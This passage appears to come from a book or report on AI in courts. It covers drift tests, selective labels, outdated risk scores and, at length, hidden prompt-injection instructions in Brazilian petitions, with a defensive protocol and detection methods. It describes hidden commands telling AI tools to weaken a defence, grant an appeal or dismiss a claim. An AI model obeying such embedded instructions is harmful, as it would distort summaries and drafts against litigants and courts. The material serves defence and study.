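For a quantity without natural bands, such as the length of a filing, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It works like this:

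1. For every possible length, calculate the share of old filings that are no longer than that, and the same share of new filings.
2. Find the length at which the two shares differ most. If 55% of old filings but only 43% of new ones have 2,000 words or fewer, and the gap is smaller everywhere else, the test statistic is 0.12.
3. Compare it with the gap that chance would exceed 5% of the time, which is about 1.36 × √((n + m) / nm) for samples of n and m filings.

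With 200 old and 200 new filings, the limit is 0.136, so a gap of 0.12 could be due to chance. With 2,000 old filings and the same 200 new ones, the limit falls to 0.10, and a gap of 0.12 is statistically significant.

### Many fields at once

Testing 20 fields separately risks a false alarm, as in the bias audit described earlier. The Bonferroni correction reduces that risk by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each field needs a p-value below 0.0025. The change in earlier convictions, with a p-value of 0.0009, would still be statistically significant.

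Testing each field separately misses changes in how the fields combine. The share of defendants under 23 and the share with a pending charge might both stay the same, while the pending charges move from older defendants to younger ones. A classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into two groups, can catch this:

1. Label every reference case "old" and every recent case "new", and take equal numbers of each.
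2. Train the classifier on half of them to tell old from new.
3. Have it guess the labels of the other half.
4. Compare its success with coin-tossing. If it gets 120 of 200 right, a coin would do as well only about once in 350 attempts.

The classifier also ranks the cases by how new they look, so a clerk can read the top 20 and see what has changed. The clerk's check is needed because a classifier will respond to any difference, even a new letterhead.

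*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) was an early comparison of methods for detecting drift. Collections of handwritten digits and small photographs were altered, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing many examples of one digit, and the study counted how often each method detected the change. The most successful method compared the probabilities that an image-recognition model produced for the old and new images, rather than the images themselves. It detected 47% of the changes with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected 21% and 67%.

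A court could copy the winning method with little effort by tracking the share of defendants whom the score rates as high risk. But this could miss a change in the cases, because different inputs can produce the same score. In the hypothetical bail formula, a missed court date and an earlier conviction together add as many points as a pending charge. If fewer defendants had pending charges and more had both a missed court date and an earlier conviction, the totals might barely change. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and expect such coincidences to be rare unless somebody arranges them.

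Their method often missed changes that affected few cases. With 200 new images, it detected the change 28% of the time when they altered 10% of the images, compared with 70% when they altered all of them. A bail form with four fields is much easier to test than an image with hundreds of pixels, so a court should do better than this with its risk scores, though it may not with long filings.

The experiment also found a harmless change. The standard collection of digits has a training part and a testing part, which are supposed to be alike. The tests found a highly significant difference between them, much of it in the sixes, which lean slightly to the right in one part, but this did not make recognition less accurate. To separate harmful changes from harmless ones, the researchers had their classifier pick the images that looked newest and checked whether the recognition model still labelled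 those correctly. They needed correct labels for only a thousandth to a hundredth of the images. A court could similarly have a lawyer check the summaries of the 30 filings that look least like the old ones.

### Looking every week

If a court tests each week's cases for drift at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, even if nothing changes. Dividing the 5% by 52 solves this but makes the test slow to detect real changes. Sequential methods let a court check as often as it likes without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm.

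One such method works like a bet. The court starts with an imaginary $1 and writes down in advance the shares it would expect under drift, say 40%, 30% and 30% for the three bands of earlier convictions. For each new case, it multiplies the money by the share expected under drift for that defendant's band, divided by the band's old share. The multiplier is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for a defendant with no earlier convictions, 0.3 / 0.3 = 1 for one or two, and 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 for three or more.

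If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the money has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. The court can therefore raise an alarm at $20, however many times it has checked. In the worked example, 80 cases multiply the money by 0.8 and 60 multiply it by 1.5, which turns $1 into about $650. At that rate the money would pass $20 after roughly 93 of the 200 cases.

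A wrong guess about the drift delays the alarm but does not add false alarms. A long period without drift is a bigger problem because the money shrinks. After 500 cases without drift, less than a millionth of a dollar would typically remain, so any later drift would take a long time to detect. The court can restart the bet every few months if it accepts a new one-in-20 risk of a false alarm each time.

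The guarantee assumes that cases arrive independently, but in a court they often don't. For example, police may arrest 40 people at one protest, all with similar charges and clean records. Counting the 40 as a single case would be a reasonable fix. Rabanser and colleagues left open the question of how to monitor continuous streams, partly because cases that arrive close together tend to be alike.

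### Comparing texts

A filing has no fields to count, so a language model first turns it into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The court can then measure how similar any two filings are and calculate the average similarity among old filings, among new filings, and between old and new filings. Adding the first two averages and subtracting twice the third gives a measure of drift called the squared maximum mean discrepancy. If the averages are 0.62, 0.66 and 0.60, the result is 0.08.

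To see whether 0.08 is more than chance, the software shuffles the labels "old" and "new" among the filings 999 times and repeats the calculation after each shuffle. If four of the shuffles give 0.08 or more, p is 5 / 1,000, or 0.005.

The court must embed the reference filings and the new ones with the same version of the same model, or it will detect the software update instead of a change in the filings. Embeddings also don't show in readable terms what has changed. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) list explaining such shifts and telling relevant ones from irrelevant ones among the technical problems that researchers still had to solve. Until researchers solve them, a court should also track simple quantities, such as words per filing, exhibits per case, the share of scanned pages and the share of parties with a lawyer. It should keep that list short,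 since Shen and colleagues warn that monitoring many measures can overwhelm staff with false alarms.

Filings written with AI are an obvious cause of this kind of drift. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Cases like this show that courts receive such filings, but not how many, because a chatbot's brief rarely attracts attention if its citations are real. A court could make a better estimate by comparing recent filings by people without lawyers with those from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If the court also opened an online portal in that time, it should compare only paper filings, so that it doesn't mistake the portal's effects for those of AI.

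A tenant who would once have written half a page about her damp flat may now use AI to file ten fluent pages, which narrows the gap between her and the landlord's lawyer. But a program that uses length as a sign of complexity would start sending simple disputes to the most experienced judges. Long filings used to indicate difficult cases. Now that anybody can produce one in a minute, the probability that a case is difficult given the length of its filing, P(Y | X), has changed.

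### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The tests so far use only inputs or outputs. They can reveal a change in P(X), but a court can't detect a change in P(Y | X) without knowing what happened to people afterwards. If it counts rearrests within two years, its newest complete figures describe people it released two years ago.

A court can observe reoffending only among defendants whom judges released, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have identical scores. The judge releases 60 and jails 40, partly because of things she hears in court, such as threats against a witness. Police rearrest 12 of the 60, or 20%. If half of the 40 in jail would also have reoffended if released, the true rate for this score is 32%.

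Selective labels can also create the appearance of drift. If a stricter judge takes over and releases only the 40 safest of the next 100 defendants, police might rearrest 4 of them. The observed rearrest rate would then fall from 20% to 10%, even though the mix of defendants had not changed.

The easiest of researchers' several partial remedies is to assume that jailed defendants would have reoffended as often as released ones with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a study of sentencing in Virginia did this. In the example, this assumption would give 20% instead of 32%, because it ignores whatever the judge knew that was not reflected in the score.

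A better method relies on the random assignment of cases to judges, which some courts use. A lenient judge and a strict judge in such a court see similar groups of defendants. Suppose each judge sees 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 reoffend, and the strict judge releases 60, of whom 9 reoffend. The lenient judge has released 30 more people and 9 more have reoffended, so the reoffending rate among the extra people released is 30%. This reasoning works only if the strict judge would have jailed everyone whom the lenient judge jailed, which is not always true of real judges. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues found that stricter judges jailed additional people from all levels of predicted risk, not just the highest.

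Nobody can observe whether the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed would have reoffended if released, so it makes sense to try a range of assumptions, as Kleinberg and colleagues did. If none of the 10 would have reoffended, the rate for all 100 is 18%, and if all of them would have, it is 28%. If the predicted rate falls outside that range, the score has a real problem.

Measuring a different outcome can also help, since a rise in rearrests may only mean more police patrols. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies that use missed court dates, which the court records itself. The court also has this data within weeks or months.

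A drafted ruling has no agreed correct answer to check it against. Reversal on appeal is a poor substitute, because it takes a long time and losing parties appeal only some cases, which is the selective labels problem again. The share of the draft that the judge rewrites is available at once, but it may fall either because the drafts have improved or because she has stopped reading them closely. Each month, a court can check a sample of drafts for details that do have right answers, such as the dates, the names and whether the draft mentions every exhibit. It can also rerun the same 50 closed cases whenever the provider updates the model. If those drafts get worse, the cause is the model and not drift in the cases, because the inputs are the same.

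### Zombie predictions

In their 2018 law review article *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson argued that bail reform itself makes risk scores outdated. Developers build the scores from the records of people whom courts released under the old rules. Reform then introduces text reminders, help with transport or supervision in the community, which make people more likely to return to court. The scores have no field for these measures, so they keep predicting the risks of the old system. Koepke and Robinson called the results "zombie predictions" and expected them to overestimate risk systematically.

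Selective labels make the problem worse. If an overestimate of risk leads a judge to jail someone, the court never learns that he would have come back.

The Intercept (2020) reported a possible example from Kentucky, where a tool rated people without a permanent address as high risk on the assumption that they would miss later court dates. A local manager of the Bail Project, a charity that pays bail and helps people attend court, said that her homeless clients did return with the organisation's help. She has an interest in defending the charity's work and gave no figures, but her account fits the mechanism that Koepke and Robinson describe. On her account, the address data are still correct, but lacking an address is a weaker predictor of missed court dates because the charity helps people attend.

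The best measurement of outdated predictions compares generations. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) followed 1,057 people from Chicago. They built models from data on those born between 1979 and 1988, using facts such as sex, self-control and family poverty to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24. The predictions matched that generation's arrest rates almost exactly. For people born in the mid-1990s, who grew up as crime was falling, the simplest model overpredicted arrests by 89%, and one with 35 features by 56%. Where the simplest model predicted that police would arrest 50 people in 100, police arrested about 27.

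An earlier paper, *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, left open whether including a person's criminal record would correct such errors. Montana and colleagues added arrests in adolescence to their models, and the overprediction persisted. It also appeared in every racial group they studied, so it is separate from racial bias. Lowering all the predictions by the same factor would not have been enough, because the relationships between the risk factors and arrest had also changed. Their case is therefore more like the text reminders than the crime wave.

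They also found that a model built on the older generation and one built on the younger agreed on only about half of the younger people they ranked in the riskiest quarter. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since the samples were small. Models built with different methods on the same people agreed more often, but the researchers do not report how much models built on two random samples of one generation would disagree.

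These were research models of a general population, not tools that courts use on defendants. The researchers think instruments for predicting reoffending probably have the same fault, and *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (Sampson, 2026), an essay for Vital City, makes this criticism of the risk tools that American lawmakers have called for. Courts have good reason to check, because many instruments add points for youth, and each year's young defendants belong to a new generation. If the 2 points for being under 23 date from a time when police arrested far more young people, they may now be too many.

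### What revalidation studies can tell a court

Supporters of risk scores can point to many studies showing that the scores still work years later and in new places. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments with AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For nine sentencing instruments, the range was 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people.

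But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a reform halved everyone's risk, the order and the AUC would stay the same, while all the predictions would be twice as high as they should be. In the Chicago data, the AUC of the model with 35 features fell only from 0.730 to 0.712 between the generations, a drop that few courts would notice, while its predictions were too high by 56%. To detect zombie predictions, a study has to measure calibration by comparing the predicted rate with the actual one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report calibration. The existing studies therefore provide good evidence that scores put people in a roughly sensible order, but weak evidence that "high risk" still means the same level of risk as it did before.

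If risk falls uniformly among defendants, a court that detains everybody above a fixed score will jail people whose real risk is now below the level officials had in mind when they set the threshold. A policy of offering extra support to the riskiest tenth still works, because the fall does not change how defendants rank.

One reply to Koepke and Robinson is that judges who decide without a risk score may also rely on outdated experience. A judge who remembers 20 years of missed hearings may underestimate how much text reminders reduce them. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* accepts that reforms change which defendants come up for a decision, but argues that a court must compare an imperfect tool with its other options. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%, so unaided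 judgment sets a low standard for a tool to meet in at least some courts. But a judge has one advantage over a tool, since a lawyer can tell her about the reminders.

Another reply is that scores change few decisions. The first randomised trial of a risk score in a court covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw PSA recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their decisions were no more or less accurate than decisions made without them. If that holds elsewhere, zombie predictions do limited damage, but the scores also do little good.

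Drift can also lead a system to underestimate risk, as in a crime wave. A reform that releases riskier people may raise the observed rate of missed hearings while reminders lower it, so a court has to measure the net effect.

The natural fix is to re-estimate the weights from recent cases. Measuring a rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points requires about 250 released people, so a court that releases 20 high-risk defendants a month needs about a year to collect enough cases and perhaps two more to count rearrests. By then another reform may have begun. The court can measure missed court dates much sooner, and reminders should change that outcome most.

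## Tampering with what the system reads

Drift tests look for changes across hundreds of cases, but someone who wants to win a single lawsuit has to change the input data only once, and will try to make the change look normal. Tampering differs from error in its intent. If a clerk attaches the wrong medical report, the AI system receives the same false file whether the clerk made a mistake or took a bribe, but only the bribed clerk has tampered with it.

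### Routes into the input data

| Route | Who can use it | Example | What the court can find in its input log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in a filing | Anyone who can file a document | Concealed text asks AI tools to leave out the other side's arguments | The instruction itself, in the extracted text |
| Forged or altered evidence | Anyone who can supply evidence | An employer backdates a warning letter | The forged letter, accurately recorded |
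| Change inside the court's own systems | Staff, suppliers and intruders | An intruder replaces an exhibit after filing | A file whose fingerprint differs from the one taken at filing |

A forged letter can deceive people as well as software, and courts have long dealt with forgery by asking for originals, questioning witnesses and appointing experts. A language model can make forgery harder to spot because it usually works from extracted text. A judge who looks at the letter may notice that the date is in a different typeface from the rest, but that clue is missing from both the extracted text and the summary. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the forgery either, since it proves only that nobody has changed the letter since the employer filed it.

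When a petition contains a hidden instruction, the judge and the opposing lawyer see an ordinary petition, but the AI tool also receives a message that neither of them can see. This resembles secretly addressing the judge's assistant, and courts generally forbid one side to communicate with the judge without the other's knowledge. A visible sentence urging the court to dismiss the claim is ordinary advocacy, even if an AI tool reads it too. Good writing is also ordinary advocacy, although style alone seemed to sway the models in Suttle and Lillis's experiment with appeal arguments.

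### Why a model may obey a document

A language model receives the judge's prompt and the filings as a single text. Developers train the model to carry out requests, but nothing in the text reliably marks who wrote what, so the model has to infer from wording and position which sentences are requests from its user. If an exhibit contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, the model may act on it as if the judge had typed it.

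Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the country's courts, also explains in a June 2026 decision, *Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000*, that models process instructions and data in the same stream of text. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for the bar association of Mato Grosso, compares the model to a handwriting expert who finds a note among the papers telling him to certify the signature as genuine. The comparison slightly understates the model's difficulty, because the expert knows that the judge doesn't slip notes between pages, while a model has only the text to go on.

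Someone who tampers with the input to a points formula can falsify a value but can't give the formula instructions. The "pending charge" field in a bail score, for example, accepts only yes or no. A language model is useful because it accepts any text, so nobody can protect it by listing the permitted inputs.

An instruction can succeed without producing a strange answer. The CNJ decision mentions silent manipulation of sorting, summaries and priorities as well as drafts. If an instruction makes the system leave one good argument out of a summary, the result looks much like a summary that left it out for lack of space.

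### The Parauapebas ruling

The best-documented case comes from Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, where a machine operator sued a farm owner for unpaid overtime and made other claims. His lawyers' petition contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other command it received. The judge, Luis Carlos de Araújo Santos Júnior, fined the two lawyers about R$84,250 (€14,000), which was 10% of the value of the claim.

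Published accounts disagree about the date of the ruling. Sagin gives 12 May 2026. AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026) reproduces a court statement with the date "Wednesday (May 12th)", but 12 May was a Tuesday. Alcântara's *Prompt injection em documentos judiciais* (2026) gives 13 May. TecnoAndroid's *Prompt injection in tribunale* reports that law professor Vladimir Aras shared the ruling on social media on 13 May. The judge most likely issued it on the Tuesday, and it became widely known the next day.

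They also disagree about who found the text. The court was using Galileu, a generative AI tool that helps judges and their staff analyse filings and draft rulings. A regional labour court in southern Brazil developed it, and the national labour courts' council then adopted it for the whole country. Sagin says the court noticed formal anomalies while examining the petition. But TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* reports that, according to the ruling, Galileu issued an alert and blocked the suspicious content. Folhapress's *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) reconciles the two versions by explaining that Galileu detected white text on a white background and the court then changed the font colour to read it.

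Galileu had blocked the sentence before it could influence a draft. The employer never answered the claim, so there was no defence for an AI tool to weaken, and the worker won part of his claim by default. The judge accepted that the sentence had done no concrete harm but ruled that the offence was complete as soon as the lawyers filed the document.

O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA* reports that the lawyers deny trying to manipulate a judicial decision. They say they aimed the hidden command at the defence pleading, which opposing lawyers write, to protect their client from AI. The command's wording partly supports them, since defendants, not judges, contest petitions. But sabotaging an opponent's software is still tampering, and the same command could have reached the court's own tool. The state bar suspended both women for 30 days,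 and they said they expected the courts to reverse the punishment.

### Other cases

In June 2026 the bar association of Rondônia, another Brazilian state, provisionally suspended a lawyer from practice after a judge found hidden commands in a petition. According to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026), the association acted before the court had formally notified it because the facts were serious and the case had drawn public attention. The published decision describes what the commands could do, so it is unclear whether they changed any output.

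By the autumn, similar cases had reached Brazil's highest courts. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026) lists several. The article promotes a detection tool from InteliLaw, a company that benefits if lawyers are worried, but it gives enough detail for anyone to check the cases.

- At the Supreme Federal Court, a security module called Maria Shield detected a concealed line in the header of a petition that told the system to refuse all GPT commands. Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined the lawyer R$5,000.
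- A few days earlier, in the same court, Justice Cristiano Zanin had dealt with small white text asking AI tools to grant an appeal. The fine was two minimum wages.
- At the Superior Court of Justice, one panel found an order to interpret a criminal appeal in the defence's favour. On the same day another panel fined a municipality 10% of the value of its case over a hidden command in an appeal that its own attorney had signed.
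- A labour court in São Paulo fined two lawyers ten minimum wages for hiding an order to draft a judgment dismissing the claim.

None of these accounts describes a draft that followed the hidden text. That is only weak evidence that hidden instructions fail, because courts learn only of attempts that somebody notices. If an instruction had worked and the summary had looked normal, nobody would have had a reason to search the petition.

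In August 2026 a Connecticut judge, Walter Spader Jr., found hidden text in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* while reading on paper. His court used no AI, so the text could not have affected its output. Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* reports that he sanctioned Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself. The judge cited the Parauapebas ruling because he had no American decision on the subject to rely on, according to the Brazilian regional court that issued the ruling.

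TecnoAndroid describes an unnamed case that predates the one in Parauapebas. A clerk became suspicious because the spacing differed between a litigant's documents. The court was lenient because the litigant was not a lawyer, but required him to file only on paper from then on. White letters still take up room on a page, so a careful reader can notice the gap without any software. Printing is an effective remedy because white text leaves no ink for a scanner to pick up, but a court that ordered everybody to file on paper would have to scan every filing.

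### Comparing the file with the page

A program can detect most concealed text by reading each page twice:

1. Extract the text stored in the file.
2. Turn the page into a picture, as a printer would, and have scanning software read the picture.
3. Line up the two texts and mark every word that is in the file but not in the picture.
4. Send long runs of marked words to a person, together with an image of the page.

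Suppose a page's file contains 412 words, 22 of which form a hidden sentence. The scanning software can read only the 390 visible words. If it misreads 1% of them, about four visible words will also fail to match, but they will be scattered, while the 22 hidden words are consecutive. A rule that flags five or more missing words in a row would catch the hidden sentence. If misreadings were independent, the chance of five in a row at any given point would be 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. But misreadings cluster around stamps, smudges and tables, so the rule would also flag some pages with no hidden text.

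Flattening goes further by giving the model only the text from the picture, which removes anything that does not show on the page. But it reintroduces the conversion errors described earlier, and it can't remove an instruction that is visible but sits where a busy reader is unlikely to look. It also destroys the evidence of attempted tampering unless the court keeps the original file. A sensible court would therefore compare the two texts before flattening the document.

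A lawyer can check a single document without a special program. Sagin suggests selecting all the text, copying it into a plain text editor and reading what appears. This takes seconds for a short petition, but few people would read 600 pages that way.

Converting filings to plain text does not by itself defend against hidden commands. According to Sagin, Codex, a national repository of Brazilian case data, held 3.6 billion plain-text documents by 2023. He expects any future audit to find hidden commands there easily. An auditor could find the words, but plain text has no colour, size or position, so she would need the original file to tell whether a sentence had been concealed.

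### Separating instructions from case material

Another defence is to tell the model which parts of the text it receives are instructions and which are evidence. Brazil's Federal Regional Court of the 5th Region wrote a set of rules for this, the PSPIJ protocol. TJAC's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026), from the state court of Acre, adopted it in July. A judge or lawyer pastes the protocol into a chatbot at the start of a session, before supplying any documents.

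Its 11 rules begin by stating that only messages the user types directly count as instructions. Everything in petitions, transcripts, images or search results is data to analyse, even if it claims to come from the court. The model must then screen the material for signs of manipulation and grade their severity. After a minor sign, it adds a warning and continues. After a serious one, such as an order to decide the case a certain way, it must withhold the draft until the user confirms she has seen the warning. Further rules restrict legal citations and the repetition of personal data. Before answering, the model must check whether it has done what the user asked or drifted towards something a filing suggested. If it is unsure, it must ask.

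The protocol works best when the user pastes each document between labels that identify who filed it. It offers the least protection when somebody has combined the documents by hand into a single PDF, because the model has to infer where one party's document ends and the other's begins.

The protocol is free and works with tools that a court cannot modify. Its weakness is that it is only more text in the same stream. It depends on the model ranking one passage above another, and the hidden instruction may already have influenced the model that checks the draft. TJAC's document says that the protocol is support and not a guarantee, that it will produce both false alarms and misses, and that users should test it on their own model first. It also acknowledges that, according to the technical literature, sophisticated attackers who adapt to a defence can get past a significant share of known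 defences.

Courts can achieve firmer separation by changing how the tool works. They can have it summarise each party's documents in a separate session. An instruction in the plaintiff's petition to omit the employer's arguments then has no effect in that session, because those arguments aren't there. The instruction could still be copied into the summary and affect a later session that combines the two summaries, so the court would need to check the summaries as well. Courts can also restrict the form of the answer. If the tool may only fill in fields for facts, claims and disputed points, each with a page number, there is no field for a sentence that simply announces a winner.

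The court should quarantine any suspicious passage the program finds, keeping it away from the model but preserving it for people to examine. In a technical note that TJAC reproduces, the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais state courts suggests filters that automatically remove hidden text and metadata. These would protect the model, but once a court deletes the passage, it cannot show the opposing party what happened, and the person who filed the document cannot show that the passage was harmless.

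Someone then has to review the passage. A reviewer who sees the flagged words next to an image of the page can usually tell what they are. This is much harder to tell from the finished summary alone, because a manipulated summary may read like a fair one.

### A thousand false alarms

Detectors also make mistakes, and the number of false alarms depends heavily on how rare tampering is. Suppose that 1 filing in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction. A detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of innocent filings. In a court system that receives 100,000 filings a year:

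- 10 filings are tampered with, and the detector flags 9 or 10 of them.
- 99,990 are innocent, and it flags 1% of them, or about 1,000.

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is genuine, although the detector sounds excellent. In general, if p is the share of filings with a hidden instruction, s the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

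With these numbers, only 0.94% of the filings the detector flags have been tampered with. If tampering were a hundred times as common, at 1 filing in 100, that share would rise to about 49%. Nobody knows the real rate of tampering, because only the detected cases are known.

A second check helps a great deal. If every flagged filing goes through another test with the same accuracy, and the two tests make their mistakes independently, a manageable number remain: about 9 genuine cases and 10 false alarms. But two programs that both make errors on old scans do not make independent mistakes, so the second test should look at something different. The first could look for text that doesn't show on the page, and the second could check whether that text addresses a machine.

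Checking 1,000 alarms at two minutes each takes about 33 hours a year, which a large court system can manage. The greater danger is that a tool blocking every flagged filing would delay 1,000 harmless ones until someone checked them. The delays probably wouldn't affect everyone equally. People without lawyers are more likely to file photographs and poor scans, so they might trigger more than their share of the alarms.

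The 95% figure may also be too high. A litigant who knows how a detector works can write something that it will miss, whereas a disease doesn't change to evade a blood test. A detection rate measured on last year's attempts may therefore overstate how many of this year's the detector will catch.

### Innocent hidden text and proof of intent

Much of the hidden text in court files is there for good reasons. When office software makes a scanned page searchable, it usually places an invisible layer of text over the picture, so a detector that flagged all invisible text would flag these scans too. Accessibility tags describe photographs and charts so that software can read the descriptions aloud to blind people. Files may also contain forgotten comments, old template text, or a name that somebody covered with a black box without deleting it.

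A reviewer can clear most scans by comparing the file with the page, because the invisible text layer repeats what the picture shows. Accessibility tags need a different test, since a description of a photograph isn't printed on the page. The reviewer has to read the tag and check whether it describes something, such as "Photograph of water damage below a window", or gives an instruction, such as an order to ignore the landlord's evidence.

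Legal documents can legitimately contain commands. Brazilian filings routinely include formulas such as "intime-se" and "cite-se", which call for someone to be notified or summoned. The PSPIJ protocol treats an instruction to decide for the claimant as a sign of manipulation, but almost every petition asks the court to rule in its author's favour. A detector that relied on such phrases alone would flag ordinary filings by honest lawyers.

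To prove tampering, the court first has to establish that a suspicious sentence was in the file as the party submitted it, and that neither conversion software nor somebody at the court added it later. It then has to rule out an ordinary function, such as a description for blind readers. Finally, it has to find out who put the sentence there and whether the person who signed the document knew. Earlier versions of the document and other filings from the same office can help. If 40 unrelated petitions contain the same sentence, it probably came from a shared template, and most of the people who signed them may never have seen it.

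The judge in Parauapebas inferred the purpose from the words themselves, which were hard to read as innocent. He cleared the client, who had no technical knowledge and no part in writing the petition, and held the lawyers responsible because drafting is exclusively their work. But a lawyer can be responsible for a document without knowing everything in it. Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* reports that one of the two lawyers says she was a former partner who handled only civil and pension cases and had no access to the file before the ruling. If this is true, she did not try to deceive anyone, though she may have been careless about her signature.

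The Minas Gerais note treats hidden prompts as inherently intentional but attributes invented citations to negligence. Its view of hidden prompts is reasonable once a court has shown that somebody concealed a command, but courts should not presume intent whenever a file contains one, because, as Estado de Minas points out, a lawyer can unknowingly copy a command from a downloaded template or someone else's draft. The same newspaper says that Brazil's higher courts have not accepted pleas of ignorance. They could argue that lawyers must know what they file, but such a rule punishes carelessness, and a court that applies it should not call the lawyer a fraudster. The difference between carelessness and fraud matters because, according to Sagin, some Brazilian scholars think that hidden commands can amount to procedural fraud, a crime with a sentence of up to two years.

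The Minas Gerais note recommends a fair first step, which is to ask the party whether the petition contains a hidden prompt before imposing a fine for offending the dignity of the court. But its sample prompt for judges instructs the AI tool, if it detects an injection, to add a chapter to the draft that condemns the party, sets the maximum fine and refers the matter to the bar and the prosecutors. A judge who followed both pieces of advice would have the punishment drafted before hearing the party's explanation. At the rates in the worked example, more than 99 of every 100 such chapters would be written against an innocent person.

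### The technical note of 9 June 2026

Four weeks after the Parauapebas ruling, the CNJ's plenary unanimously approved guidance for all the courts it supervises. CNJ's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026) proposes measures and does not order them. It builds on Resolution 615/2025, the council's general rules for AI in courts, and on Proseg-IA, a proposed national programme against manipulation of judicial AI. Its 18 measures are:

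| Measure | Content |
|---|---|
| a | Ratify the national AI committee's technical opinion and leave room for separate guidance later |
| b | Support Proseg-IA as the main programme |
| c | Use Sinapses, the national register of judicial AI, to list every system and its exposure to manipulation |
| d | Take in documents safely, preserving details such as font colour, size and position |
| e | Preferably prepare documents in a separate system before any generative model reads them |
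| f | Separate visible text from suspicious content, and quarantine, preserve and log the latter |
| g | Treat filings, attachments, metadata, scanned text and outside databases as untrusted, and label them as such for the model |
| h | Filter outputs with fixed rules outside the model, to stop leaks and plainly unsuitable answers |
| i | Prevent summarising, sorting and research tools from producing text that looks like a judicial decision |
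| j | Require structured answers that cite evidence in the file |
| k | Recognise that output filters are necessary but not sufficient |
| l | Keep logs that link inputs, passages used, answers, versions, alerts and users |
| m | Record in the case file any manipulation that an AI system detects, and leave the response to the judge |
| n | Train judges, staff and technical teams before and during use |
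| o | Follow the judiciary's existing cybersecurity rules when an incident occurs |
| p | Introduce the measures in phases, starting with the riskiest systems |
| q | Adjust the requirements to each court's capacity and each system's risk |
| r | Carry out the more complex work through an existing security programme, Justiça [+Segura] |

Measures d to g matter most, because they act before the model reads anything. Output filters act too late to stop subtle manipulation. A filter can block a summarising tool from writing "I find for the plaintiff", because that phrase doesn't belong in a summary, but it has nothing to block when a summary leaves out one argument. The CNJ makes this point and says that human review is not sufficient either. In a busy court, review can become a formality unless the reviewer can see the sources, the logs and the suspicious passages.

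Unlike a silent filter, measure m gives the parties a record of detected hidden content. A suggested entry lists the document, the type of hidden content, the time of detection, the model version, and whether the system quarantined or processed the content. The opposing party therefore learns of the attempt even if it had no effect.

But the court can record only what its system detects. The academic paper *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual* makes this criticism in its subtitle, which calls detection insufficient and the failure to detect itself a violation of the CNJ's rules. Once lawyers are used to seeing entries about detected manipulation, they may assume that a file without one is clean, even though the detector may have missed something. Judging by their public documentation, Sagin doubts that most Brazilian court systems have automatic filters and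 thinks they rely mainly on human review and logs. Galileu and Maria Shield show that some do have them.

The note sets no acceptable rate of missed attempts or false alarms, so a court could adopt every measure without knowing how well its detector works. It recommends tests with specially prepared documents and warns that very short tests give false confidence. A court could do this by regularly running harmless test files through a copy of its system. If the court uses 60 varied files and the detector catches them all, the true miss rate for files of that kind is probably below 5%. If it catches all of only ten files, the miss rate could still be about 26%. Neither result is much evidence of how well the detector catches kinds of concealment that the testers didn't think of.

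### Records changed inside the court

All of these checks examine documents as they arrive, so they don't protect against someone later changing a document in the database the AI tool reads.

On 7 August 2025 the Administrative Office of the US Courts announced extra protection for sensitive case documents after what it called sophisticated and persistent cyberattacks on the federal courts' case management system. Politico had reported the breach the day before, along with fears that the intruders had learned the identities of confidential informants. The New York Times later reported evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible.

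The breach mainly raised concerns about secrecy, but an AI tool that summarises stored records also needs those records to be unaltered. One of Politico's anonymous sources said that intruders had tampered with about a dozen dockets (the official lists of filings and events) in one district. Another source knew of no tampering but thought it possible. The Administrative Office did not say in its announcement whether anyone had changed a record, how many documents the intruders had reached, or how long they had been inside. Nothing in these accounts links the breach to an AI system's output. The courts may be unable to rule out small changes without an independent record of what each file contained before the attack.

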